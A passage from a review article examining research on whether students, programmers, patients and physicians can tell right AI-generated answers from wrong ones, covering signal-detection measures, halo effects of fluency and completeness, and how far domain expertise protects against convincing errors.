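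According to the abstract, students rated this answer as highly as the correct one. But in the detailed results, they rated the correct one significantly higher for accuracy, although the difference was small. They rated the language of the two answers about equally. So even on the hardest question, students as a group did not prefer the flawed answer.

Answers that students rated higher for language also tended to get higher accuracy ratings, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Dahlkemper and colleagues interpret this to mean that good writing made answers seem more accurate, which would be a halo effect. But students who spot a mistake may also find the text less clear. The researchers did not vary the writing while keeping the physics the same, so the correlations can't separate these two effects.

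### Programmers judging AI-written checks

Later research asked people whether an answer was right, which tests their ability to tell right from wrong answers more directly than asking which of two they prefer. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a program's result is correct. Each participant judged ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, about half of them wrong.

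The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but also 51% of the wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 (weak discrimination) and a c of about −0.3 (a tendency to accept). Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The most misleading assertion concerned a program that returns the items two lists have in common, each only once. The assertion failed to remove repeats from the first list. If the first list was 1, 1, 2 and the second was 1, 4, the program would correctly return a single 1, but the assertion would report an error because it required two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% accepted a correct assertion for the same program.

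Explanations of the assertions did not clearly help. Programmers were right 54% of the time when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions and 63% of the time when they had no explanation, though that difference may be due to chance. They were still more confident with the incomplete explanation. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that long explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

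Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually gave a specific input on which it would fail. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included seven of the 11 mistakes. In the main experiment, programmers took an average of 123 seconds to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one, which suggests that some accepted plausible code before testing it.

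The assertions came from old models, and programmers rarely see as many wrong ones as this experiment included. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers judged more accurately.

### Students judging newer chatbots

Students in a study with a newer model were much better at catching errors. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave 38 engineering students two right and two wrong solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to basic problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. Students accepted 8% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21% of the right ones. This gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.3, so they told right solutions from wrong ones well but leaned toward rejecting.

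It may have helped the students that they had studied at least one of the two subjects, that the problems were short enough to solve independently, and that the survey asked how confident they were in detecting AI errors before showing them any solutions. There were only two wrong solutions, so the result also depends heavily on how obvious those errors were. More frequent AI use was correlated with less accurate judgements (−0.36), but the study can't show whether it caused them.

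Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, 100 times each. It answered correctly 76% of the time overall, but on two questions it chose the same wrong option every time, so asking again would not have exposed those errors.

People catch far fewer errors when they use a chatbot to learn something new. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. The 177 learners had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Their accuracy on the practice problems was between 25% and 30%, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made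 no errors.

Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with the error. Accuracy fell further among learners with less prior knowledge. The large fall suggests that many did not notice the errors, though some may have noticed without reporting them. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a participant who solved a game theory problem correctly, then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

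Whether students prefer AI answers also depends on who wrote the alternative. According to *Flawed but Memorable* (2026), earlier studies found that students rated AI explanations of code as more accurate and easier to understand than explanations by other students. But *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a Java course in which students found their instructor's feedback more useful than GPT-4's, without knowing which was which. The students who received the instructor's feedback also improved their work more. Students may often be right to prefer an AI explanation to another student's, so a preference for AI is not itself evidence of poor judgement.

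### When wrong answers are rarer

In the Stack Overflow study, ChatGPT was wrong about half the time. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a software project written entirely by AI, found that about 94% of the AI's checkable factual statements were accurate. Two AI systems graded the statements, and a human who checked a sample of their verdicts agreed with 98% of that sample. When the AI diagnosed the cause of a problem, one grader rated 89% of its diagnoses accurate.

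In teaching, AI's accuracy also varies with the task. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), 92.5% of the AI's written hints were helpful, but only 66% of the examples it wrote for testing students' programs were valid.

The value of a reader's judgement changes when fewer answers are wrong, even if the reader's ability stays the same. The table applies the acceptance rates from two of the studies above to 100 answers, first with 52 wrong and then with six.

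| Acceptance rates from | Wrong answers among 100 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (programmers) | 52 | 27 | 13 |
| Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (programmers) | 6 | 3 | 25 |
| Deutsch and Oca (students) | 52 | 4 | 10 |
| Deutsch and Oca (students) | 6 | 0.5 | 20 |

Two-thirds of the answers that the programmers reject are wrong when there are 52 wrong answers, but only about one in nine is wrong when there are six. The students would do better, but they would still reject about 20 right answers to catch five or six wrong ones. Accepting every answer would give 94 correct decisions, compared with about 80 for the students.

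However, rejecting a right answer may take a few minutes of extra checking, while accepting a wrong one may waste a day's work. At the students' rates, judging each answer is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. At the programmers' rates, it has to be more than about eight times as bad.

These calculations assume that people would accept and reject answers at the same rates if errors were rarer, but they would probably become more trusting. In 2023, the physics students in Germany had only moderate expectations that chatbots would answer accurately. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 79% of 52 physics students agreed that language models can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy. People who trusted chatbots more would reject fewer right answers, but they would also accept a larger share of the remaining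 errors.

Programmers can sometimes discover those errors by running the code. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a developer who called an AI suggestion correct, then got an error message and realised that the approach was wrong. Students who read a wrong explanation may get no such warning. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 7% of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a practice statistics exam, even though the AI had the instructors' correct answers. The study's definition of an error included anything that might confuse a student, but some could have taught students something false without their noticing.

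## Physicians and patients rating the same medical answers

When physicians and patients rate the same medical answers, the patients must rely mostly on surface cues, while the physicians can also make domain checks. A difference between their ratings may therefore show what the checks add. Researchers have made many such comparisons, partly because websites hold thousands of patients' questions with doctors' replies.

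Patients and physicians can give similar average ratings even when only the physicians notice errors. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and both groups rate the right answers 4.4 out of 5, but patients rate the wrong ones 4.3 and physicians rate them 3.0. The overall averages are then 4.39 for patients and 4.26 for physicians. It is more informative to compare how much lower each group rates wrong answers than right ones. To measure that, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and they usually ask other physicians.

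### From professional raters to the public

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that physicians had answered on Reddit. Many later studies start from this one, which had no patients among its raters. According to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, licensed health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They did not assess whether the answers were factually accurate, as Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues point out in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025). ChatGPT's answers were also longer, with a median of 211 words against 52 for the physicians' answers.

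Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, later found the same preference among 1,454 US adults, who each rated one answer to one of 65 questions from the original set. The researchers told each participant whether a physician or a chatbot had written the answer, but this information was often false.

| Average rating for quality, out of 5 | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
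|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Physicians' answers | 3.22 | 3.10 |

People rated ChatGPT's answers higher whichever label they saw, and the label affected their ratings much less than the text did. Trained assistants who did not know who had written the answers found the physicians' answers much more hurried and ChatGPT's better structured. These are surface cues, but nobody checked the medical content in this study either, so ChatGPT's answers may also have been medically better. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, reports that higher ratings for empathy sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

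### Answers that physicians objected to

Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, tested whether patients notice harmful advice. They took 100 questions that German patients had asked doctors on a website, 20 from each of five fields such as paediatrics and general surgery, and had ChatGPT (GPT-4) answer them. In a blind rating, 64 patients scored the doctors' and ChatGPT's answers for empathy and usefulness. Fifteen specialists, three for each field, scored the answers for empathy, usefulness and correctness, and marked any that contained potentially harmful advice.

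Patients and specialists both preferred ChatGPT's answers to the doctors'. Patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 2.98 for the doctors', and specialists rated them 4.51 for correctness, compared with 3.55. But 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist, mostly because they told the patient too little or could lead to too much or too little diagnosis or treatment. Specialists gave these answers an average of 3.84 for correctness, compared with 4.62 for the others, while patients rated the two sets about equally.

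Recognising the harmful advice required detailed knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer. This is in published guidelines, but few patients are likely to know it.

The researchers asked patients how empathetic the answers were and whether they would have helped, but not whether they were correct. A patient could doubt an answer and still find it helpful. However, the specialists also rated usefulness, giving the flagged answers 3.93 and the others 4.59. The choice of question therefore doesn't fully explain why patients didn't rate the flagged answers lower, although specialists may make little distinction between usefulness and correctness.

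A more serious problem is that the specialists who flagged the answers also rated them. Someone who has called an answer harmful is unlikely to give it full marks for correctness. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists objected, and for the other answer two did. If the specialists who did not object gave these answers the usual 4.6, an average rating of about 2.4 from the objectors would account for the whole drop. In 31 of the 48 verdicts on the flagged answers, a specialist in the field saw no potential harm, and apparently the patients didn't either.

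The patients' general preference for ChatGPT was reasonable by the specialists' standards. The specialists rated ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful about 5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the website doctors' answers. A friendly tone or a full explanation may therefore have been a valid cue for choosing between the two sources. But people who ask only a chatbot need to pick out its worst answers, and these cues would not help if those answers were just as friendly and full as the rest.

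*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; later version in *NEJM AI*, 2025) compared answers from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, with answers from doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged GPT-3's answers to 150 questions and rated 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The researchers then chose 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 answers by doctors, and 96 members of the public each rated ten of these without knowing the source.

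| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| How well readers felt they understood it, out of 5 | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Average length in words | 44 | 40 | 47 |

The low-accuracy AI answers did better than the doctors' answers (87% against 81%), but chance could easily explain the difference, and the researchers had not sorted the doctors' answers by accuracy. Discrimination depends on the difference between the high-accuracy AI answers (95%) and the low-accuracy ones (87%). If the high-accuracy answers count as right and the low-accuracy ones as wrong, these rates give a d′ of about 0.5 (weak discrimination) and a c of about −1.4 (a strong tendency to accept). This difference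 could also be due to chance.

Fluency may partly explain why people liked the AI answers, since readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand. When a football player asked how to tape his fingers to prevent injury, for example, the doctor wrote a run of loosely joined clauses with several typing errors, while GPT-3 wrote a few tidy sentences. A standard readability formula found no clear difference between the three kinds of answer, but such formulas measure word and sentence length and ignore typing errors. Length can't explain the preference, because the three kinds did not differ clearly in length and the doctors' answers were slightly longer than the others.

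Another person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described how a tube drains the air. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, which sounds suitably cautious.

However, an answer could be rated "low accuracy" without being wrong. The physicians chose yes, maybe or no when asked whether everything in an answer was accurate, and "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. An answer that got three maybes and one yes counted as low accuracy, so a member of the public who called it valid had not necessarily made a mistake.

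### Completeness and accuracy

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of comparisons between AI and physician answers, found that people often judged the AI answers more complete. If completeness creates a halo effect, AI answers should benefit from it.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, used 263 questions from a Chinese book about inflammatory bowel disease. Specialists had written most of the book's answers. In a blind rating, three other specialists and three patients with the disease compared the book's answers with those from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They preferred ChatGPT's answer 48.4% of the time, and both groups found its answers more complete.

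ChatGPT's answers and the book's had almost the same overall average for accuracy, 4.12 and 4.11. But the specialists rated the book's answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's higher.

For ChatGPT's answers, the accuracy and completeness ratings had a correlation of 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variation (0.76²). A halo effect could produce this correlation, but accurate answers may also tend to be more complete. An answer that recommends a drug without saying who must not take it is incomplete, and it may also mislead readers about the drug's safety. The correlation was similar for the book's answers, at 0.79, and neither figure can distinguish between these explanations.

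Patients rated ChatGPT higher for both completeness and accuracy, as a halo effect would predict. Specialists also rated it more complete but less accurate, so they must have judged the two qualities at least partly separately. The format of ChatGPT's answers, typically a short introduction, a list of points and a conclusion, may have helped them seem complete. One specialist called the answers superficial and criticised the information they gave on how well medicines work and when to monitor them.

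This evidence is weak because each group had only three people, so one generous patient could have produced much of the difference. Yan and colleagues dismissed a difference in empathy (p = 0.03) because they had run many tests, and the same caution applies to the specialists' preference for the book's accuracy (p = 0.02). The study also had no independent answer key.

The specialists may not have been neutral either. All three co-wrote the study, and the book came partly from the research team's own hospital centre. Two of the six evaluators said near the end that they could tell the two styles apart, so the specialists may have recognised and preferred the way their colleagues write. A better way to test the halo effect would be to add harmless extra points to an answer, leave its errors unchanged, and check whether people rate it as more accurate.

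### How far physicians' verdicts can be trusted

How physicians rate an answer can depend on who they think wrote it. The four physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers for Shekar and colleagues knew that an AI had written them. To see whether this mattered, the researchers had three of these physicians also rate the HealthTap doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians then rated both sets of answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers added up each answer's three ratings in each condition, for a maximum score of 9.

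| Combined score, out of 9 | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source known | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Accuracy, source hidden | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Completeness, source known | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Completeness, source hidden | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Physicians rated the AI answers clearly lower only when they knew the source. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or knowing the source may have made them check more carefully and find real problems. Different physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, so the three who knew it may also have had stricter standards for this kind of answer.

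Whatever the reason, this affects the experiment with the public, because the physicians who labelled the answers knew that an AI had written them. Physicians who did not know gave the full set of AI answers an average of 8.1 out of 9 for accuracy, so they would probably have labelled far fewer as low accuracy. The public accepted some answers labelled as low accuracy that might also have satisfied a physician who did not know their source.

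*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the later version, states that experts, among others, found AI answers more thorough and accurate than doctors' answers. The scores above do not support this, since the AI answers scored no higher than the doctors'.

In a separate experiment, Shekar and colleagues showed members of the public answers with labels that were often false about who had written them. People rated the high-accuracy AI answers 4.55 out of 5 for trustworthiness when they were labeled as written by a doctor, and 4.10 when they were labeled as written by an AI. The labels made no clear difference for the low-accuracy answers.

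Physicians also disagree about errors when they read the same answers under the same conditions. Krichevsky and colleagues studied 70 questions that doctors and medical students had sent to a drug information centre at a German university hospital. The centre's team had answered them, and a senior physician had approved each answer. Three evaluators with different amounts of experience compared these answers with GPT-3.5's.

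| Evaluator's experience | Chatbot answers with an error | Physicians' answers with an error | Questions for which the evaluator preferred the physicians' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 6% | 69 of 70 |
| 4 years | 33% | 7% | 68 of 70 |
| 23 years | 56% | 17% | 70 of 70 |

The most experienced evaluator reported the most errors, but the evaluator with four years' experience reported fewer than the one with a single year. Only one person represented each level, so the differences may reflect personal habits rather than experience. The most experienced evaluator also reported more errors in the physicians' answers, which could mean better detection or a stricter standard. There was no answer key to determine which. The evaluators sometimes counted omissions as errors, which may explain part of the disagreement.

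The evaluators agreed much more about which answer they preferred than about which answers contained errors. Their agreement was 0.94 for preference and 0.49 for errors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their preferences therefore probably depended on more than the errors they found. They may have valued how well an answer fitted the patient, but they may also have favoured human authors. Although the researchers had hidden the source, the evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers at least 99% of the time.

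Some of GPT-3.5's errors were serious. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The physicians' worst errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that two medicines together increase the risk of bleeding.

The chatbot's answers were more than twice as long as the physicians', with a median of 186 words against 77, but the evaluators did not prefer them. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, health professionals had preferred the chatbot's longer answers. That study used questions from the public and compared the chatbot's answers with replies on a web forum. At the drug information centre, the questions were about particular patients' medicines, and a specialist had reviewed the physicians' answers. The questions given to the chatbot were also in German and contained unexplained medical abbreviations.

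### When patients trusted the chatbot less

Patients don't always prefer a chatbot's answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists (cancer specialists) in China. They gave the patients' messages to GPT-4 and had its answers compared with the original ones. Three other oncologists judged accuracy, completeness and safety, while 20 other cancer patients judged completeness and trustworthiness. In 2,364 of the consultations, patients wanted an explanation of symptoms or test results, and in the other 1,893 they wanted help with a decision, such as which treatment to have.

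| | Explanations | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers in which oncologists found an error | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4's answers in which oncologists found an error | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Doctors' answers that patients found at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4's answers that patients found at least moderately trustworthy | 77.6% | 50.7% |

For decisions, patients trusted GPT-4 far less than the doctors, although the oncologists found errors in only 3.1% of its answers. For explanations, patients trusted the two equally, although GPT-4 made more errors than the doctors and the difference was larger than for decisions. Bai and colleagues report that the difference in errors for explanations was not statistically significant, but a rough calculation from their counts suggests that it was. Either way, errors can't explain most of the patients' distrust.

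The patients may have noticed that GPT-4 had less information about the person asking. Patients often leave out their medical history when they write to their own doctor, who already knows it. GPT-4 had only the messages and could not ask questions. In one case, it attributed a patient's persistent back pain to muscles or joints. The patient had had breast cancer, so a doctor would have considered whether the cancer had spread.

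The two groups also meant different things by completeness. The oncologists looked for missing medical information, and judged 97.6% of GPT-4's answers about decisions fully complete. The patients considered whether an answer dealt with everything the person had asked, which takes no medical training. They rated only 64.7% of GPT-4's answers at least moderately complete, compared with 88.1% of the doctors' answers.

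The groups also disagreed about empathy. The oncologists found GPT-4 more empathetic than the doctors, while the patients found it less empathetic. In the study by Yan and colleagues, patients also found the doctors' answers more empathetic, but specialists saw no difference. The patients in both studies had the disease in question, and they may want something different from a reply than the members of the public whom Ruben and colleagues asked to imagine being a patient.

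This result shows that patients do not always fall for a chatbot's polished answers. It does not show that they could spot errors, because the published results compare the two sources without showing whether patients gave lower ratings to the 59 answers about decisions that contained errors. Each patient also read more than 400 consultations, and fatigue could have made their ratings less careful.

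### Answers from newer chatbots

Most of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer models give better answers. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, evaluators rated answers to health questions from Reddit. They scored the answers from both GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro above those from users the site had tagged as physicians on nearly every quality, apart from the use of references. As models improve, fewer answers contain obvious errors, so researchers have to test whether readers notice smaller differences.

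In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 answer 30 medical questions from Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models, rating GPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well.

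The physicians marked almost none of the answers as containing invented facts, so the experiment could not show whether laypeople would notice plain falsehoods. The two groups also rated different qualities. Laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they were, but not how accurate or complete. The researchers limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have made them less complete, though laypeople might reasonably find a shorter answer just as useful.

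The relationship between the two groups' ratings varied by model. Laypeople put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians found more accurate. The GPT-5 answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. Detail that makes an answer more correct can evidently also make it less useful, if the person who asked can't follow it.

A correct warning may not help if it is hard to find. *MedRedFlag* (2026) studied questions from patients who had a false belief about their health. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed the false belief, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, if someone asks how to tell whether a dangerous diet is working, a chatbot may advise against the diet but still explain what to monitor. A patient may read mainly the instructions and miss the warning that a physician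 checking the whole answer would find, although the review did not test this with patients.

Laypeople can recognise some bad medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. The advice was accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five. On average, 75% of participants agreed that advice was accurate when it was, and 23% when it was not. This gives a c close to zero and a d′ of about 1.4, much better than the 0.5 for the public's ratings of GPT-3's answers.

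People were best at recognising errors in advice about complaints that many of them had probably dealt with. About 77% disagreed that the wrong advice about heartburn was accurate, and 71% disagreed about the child's fever. Only 42% disagreed in each of the cases of chest pain and headache with disturbed vision. This fits the idea that people without medical training can make domain checks on familiar complaints. Chest pain is less familiar to most people, and wrong advice about it can be far more dangerous.

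The test was probably easier than judging real answers. An AI had written the inaccurate advice on request, so its errors may have been more obvious than those a chatbot makes by accident. Each participant also saw three conversations about each complaint, two with accurate advice and one with inaccurate, and could notice that one disagreed with the others. Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without having a clinician check it.

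## Whether expertise protects against convincing wrong answers

People who learn afterwards which answers were right can work out which cues deserve trust. Experts who read AI answers seldom get this outcome feedback, but they often had plenty of it on similar questions during their training. A radiologist, for example, may have compared many scans with biopsy results. The argument that such knowledge can stand in for feedback on a new answer has four premises:

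1. The expert has relevant knowledge that does not come from the answer.
2. The expert uses that knowledge to check the answer.
3. The checks separate right answers from wrong ones.
4. Surface cues, or the mere fact that an AI gave the answer, do not override the result of the checks.

If all four premises hold, an expert can reject a convincing wrong answer without learning the outcome. But they must all hold for the same answer, so small failure rates compound. If each premise held 85% of the time when the previous ones did, the expert would catch 0.85⁴, or about 52%, of the wrong answers and miss almost half.

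### Laypeople and doctors judging skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared how laypeople and doctors respond to right and wrong AI advice. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople read a short guide to melanoma, a skin cancer, and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI gave a verdict on each photograph, ten of them correct and two wrong.

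The researchers randomly assigned people to receive one of four kinds of advice. One group saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. The other three groups also saw either a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, a few similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the first AI's prediction, whether right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason.

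| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The AI was usually right, so its advice raised laypeople's overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that wrong advice did more harm than right advice did good. This is partly because laypeople already judged about 70% of the images correctly, so right advice could raise their accuracy by at most 30 points, while wrong advice could lower it by up to 70.

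If laypeople were equally good at both sets of images, those who saw the written explanation corrected about 44% of their mistakes when the AI was right and gave up about 30% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Those who saw only the prediction corrected about 28% and gave up about 21%. The written explanation therefore made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, laypeople gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. GPT-4V seldom invented features, but it often pointed to ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Laypeople had just learnt that asymmetry is a warning sign, so anyone who saw some in the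 photograph would probably have felt that they had checked the explanation.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without advice, the physicians' first choice was right for only 11.5% of the images, and AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever kind of advice they saw.

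The physicians' accuracy of about 12% had little room to fall, so a small drop would not show that they resisted wrong advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that they did resist it, the headline summary of Zewe's article is that clinicians "caught AI errors", and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall. Suppose physicians would be right about 12 of 100 images on which the AI is wrong, and they adopt its diagnosis half of the time. They lose six right diagnoses, and in another 44 cases they replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves their accuracy unchanged. Laypeople who start at 70% and defer just as often lose 35 percentage points.

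For each kind of advice, physicians made only about 95 judgements in which the AI was wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a six-point fall. If their accuracy on those images was close to their average, they got most of the images wrong with or without the AI.

A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were right only about images that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. However, this measure also counts people who ignored the AI and didn't know the diagnosis, so the students may have known less rather than deferred more. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who never looked at the AI's advice would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of misdiagnosing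 two images that the AI got wrong.

The physicians' confidence is better evidence that expertise protected them. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Laypeople's confidence matched their accuracy less well when they read explanations of wrong predictions. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence. The physicians also gained least from the written explanations (17.7 points, compared with 25.8 from the prediction alone), though that difference could be due to chance.

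The participants saw only photographs, but a physician would normally also examine the patient and ask about symptoms. The researchers told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which may have made its explanations sound more confident than usual.

### Whether the expert has relevant knowledge

A physician who can name the right skin disease about one time in eight is close to a novice at that task, whatever their qualifications. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied 105 physicians who could have no relevant knowledge, because the disease and its treatment were fictitious. An AI had supposedly sorted 60 patients into those who were highly sensitive to the treatment and those who were not. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

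The AI's labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the right rating for the treatment's effectiveness was 50 out of 100. The physicians rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians had outcome feedback throughout, but the labels affected which outcomes they saw. They treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated, so it was hard to see how many would have recovered anyway. The rating of 69.5 is close to the recovery rate among treated patients, so the physicians may not have subtracted the recoveries that would have happened without treatment. In a second experiment the treatment did nothing, and the physicians didn't notice. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public.

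A defender of expertise can accept this objection because it concerns relying on a person's profession. The premise requires knowledge of the matter in question, which the experiment excluded by design. Specific knowledge appears to matter when people differ in it. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people with more expertise in skin disease deferred less, even after the researchers allowed for whether they were physicians or students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions, reports that more training greatly reduced the odds of following the AI's errors, but it had only 20 participants, all of them residents (doctors in specialist training).

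Experts often consult an AI because they do not know the answer themselves. A cardiologist has little reason to ask about something every cardiologist knows. Experts may therefore be least able to judge the answers to the questions they ask.

### Whether the expert uses it

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at a hospital in Israel chose 50 dilemmas about their own patients that they could not settle without consulting the medical literature. For half of the dilemmas, the physicians questioned three AI systems themselves: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and OpenEvidence, a tool designed for medicine. For the other half, they rated three AI responses and one by a human researcher without knowing which was which. All four responses had a similar length, layout and style.

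The physicians' median satisfaction with the AI responses was 4 out of 5 in both stages. The researchers then found that about 65% of o1's references did not exist, while all of OpenEvidence's did, yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all the AI responses, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality and relevance of the references.

In the blind ratings, the physicians scored the human researchers' responses slightly higher for reliability, new information and clarity, though not significantly higher overall. All of the references in those responses were real. The physicians may have recognised better content without looking up any references.

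The study also did not measure whether the medical advice was right, and advice can be sound even when a reference is invented. Five physicians are too few to show how common the behaviour is. But they had chosen questions that required the literature, so the references were among the few things they could have checked. The scientists who judged answers about their own papers behaved similarly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that only one in ten of them set out to check the citations.

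Experts who skip a check may still be able to make it, though, as some of the scientists did when prompted. How much experts check also depends on how much effort it takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Time pressure also makes people rely on AI more, as pathologists did in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). When they gave in to wrong advice, their performance also fell more than the time limit alone would explain. But relying on the AI can help a hurried person if the AI is accurate. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a 2025 experiment, people used an automated system to help them decide whether faces matched. They followed it most when they had the least time, which was also when it improved their accuracy most.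 They did not accept significantly more of its errors under time pressure, but it made too few errors to be sure.

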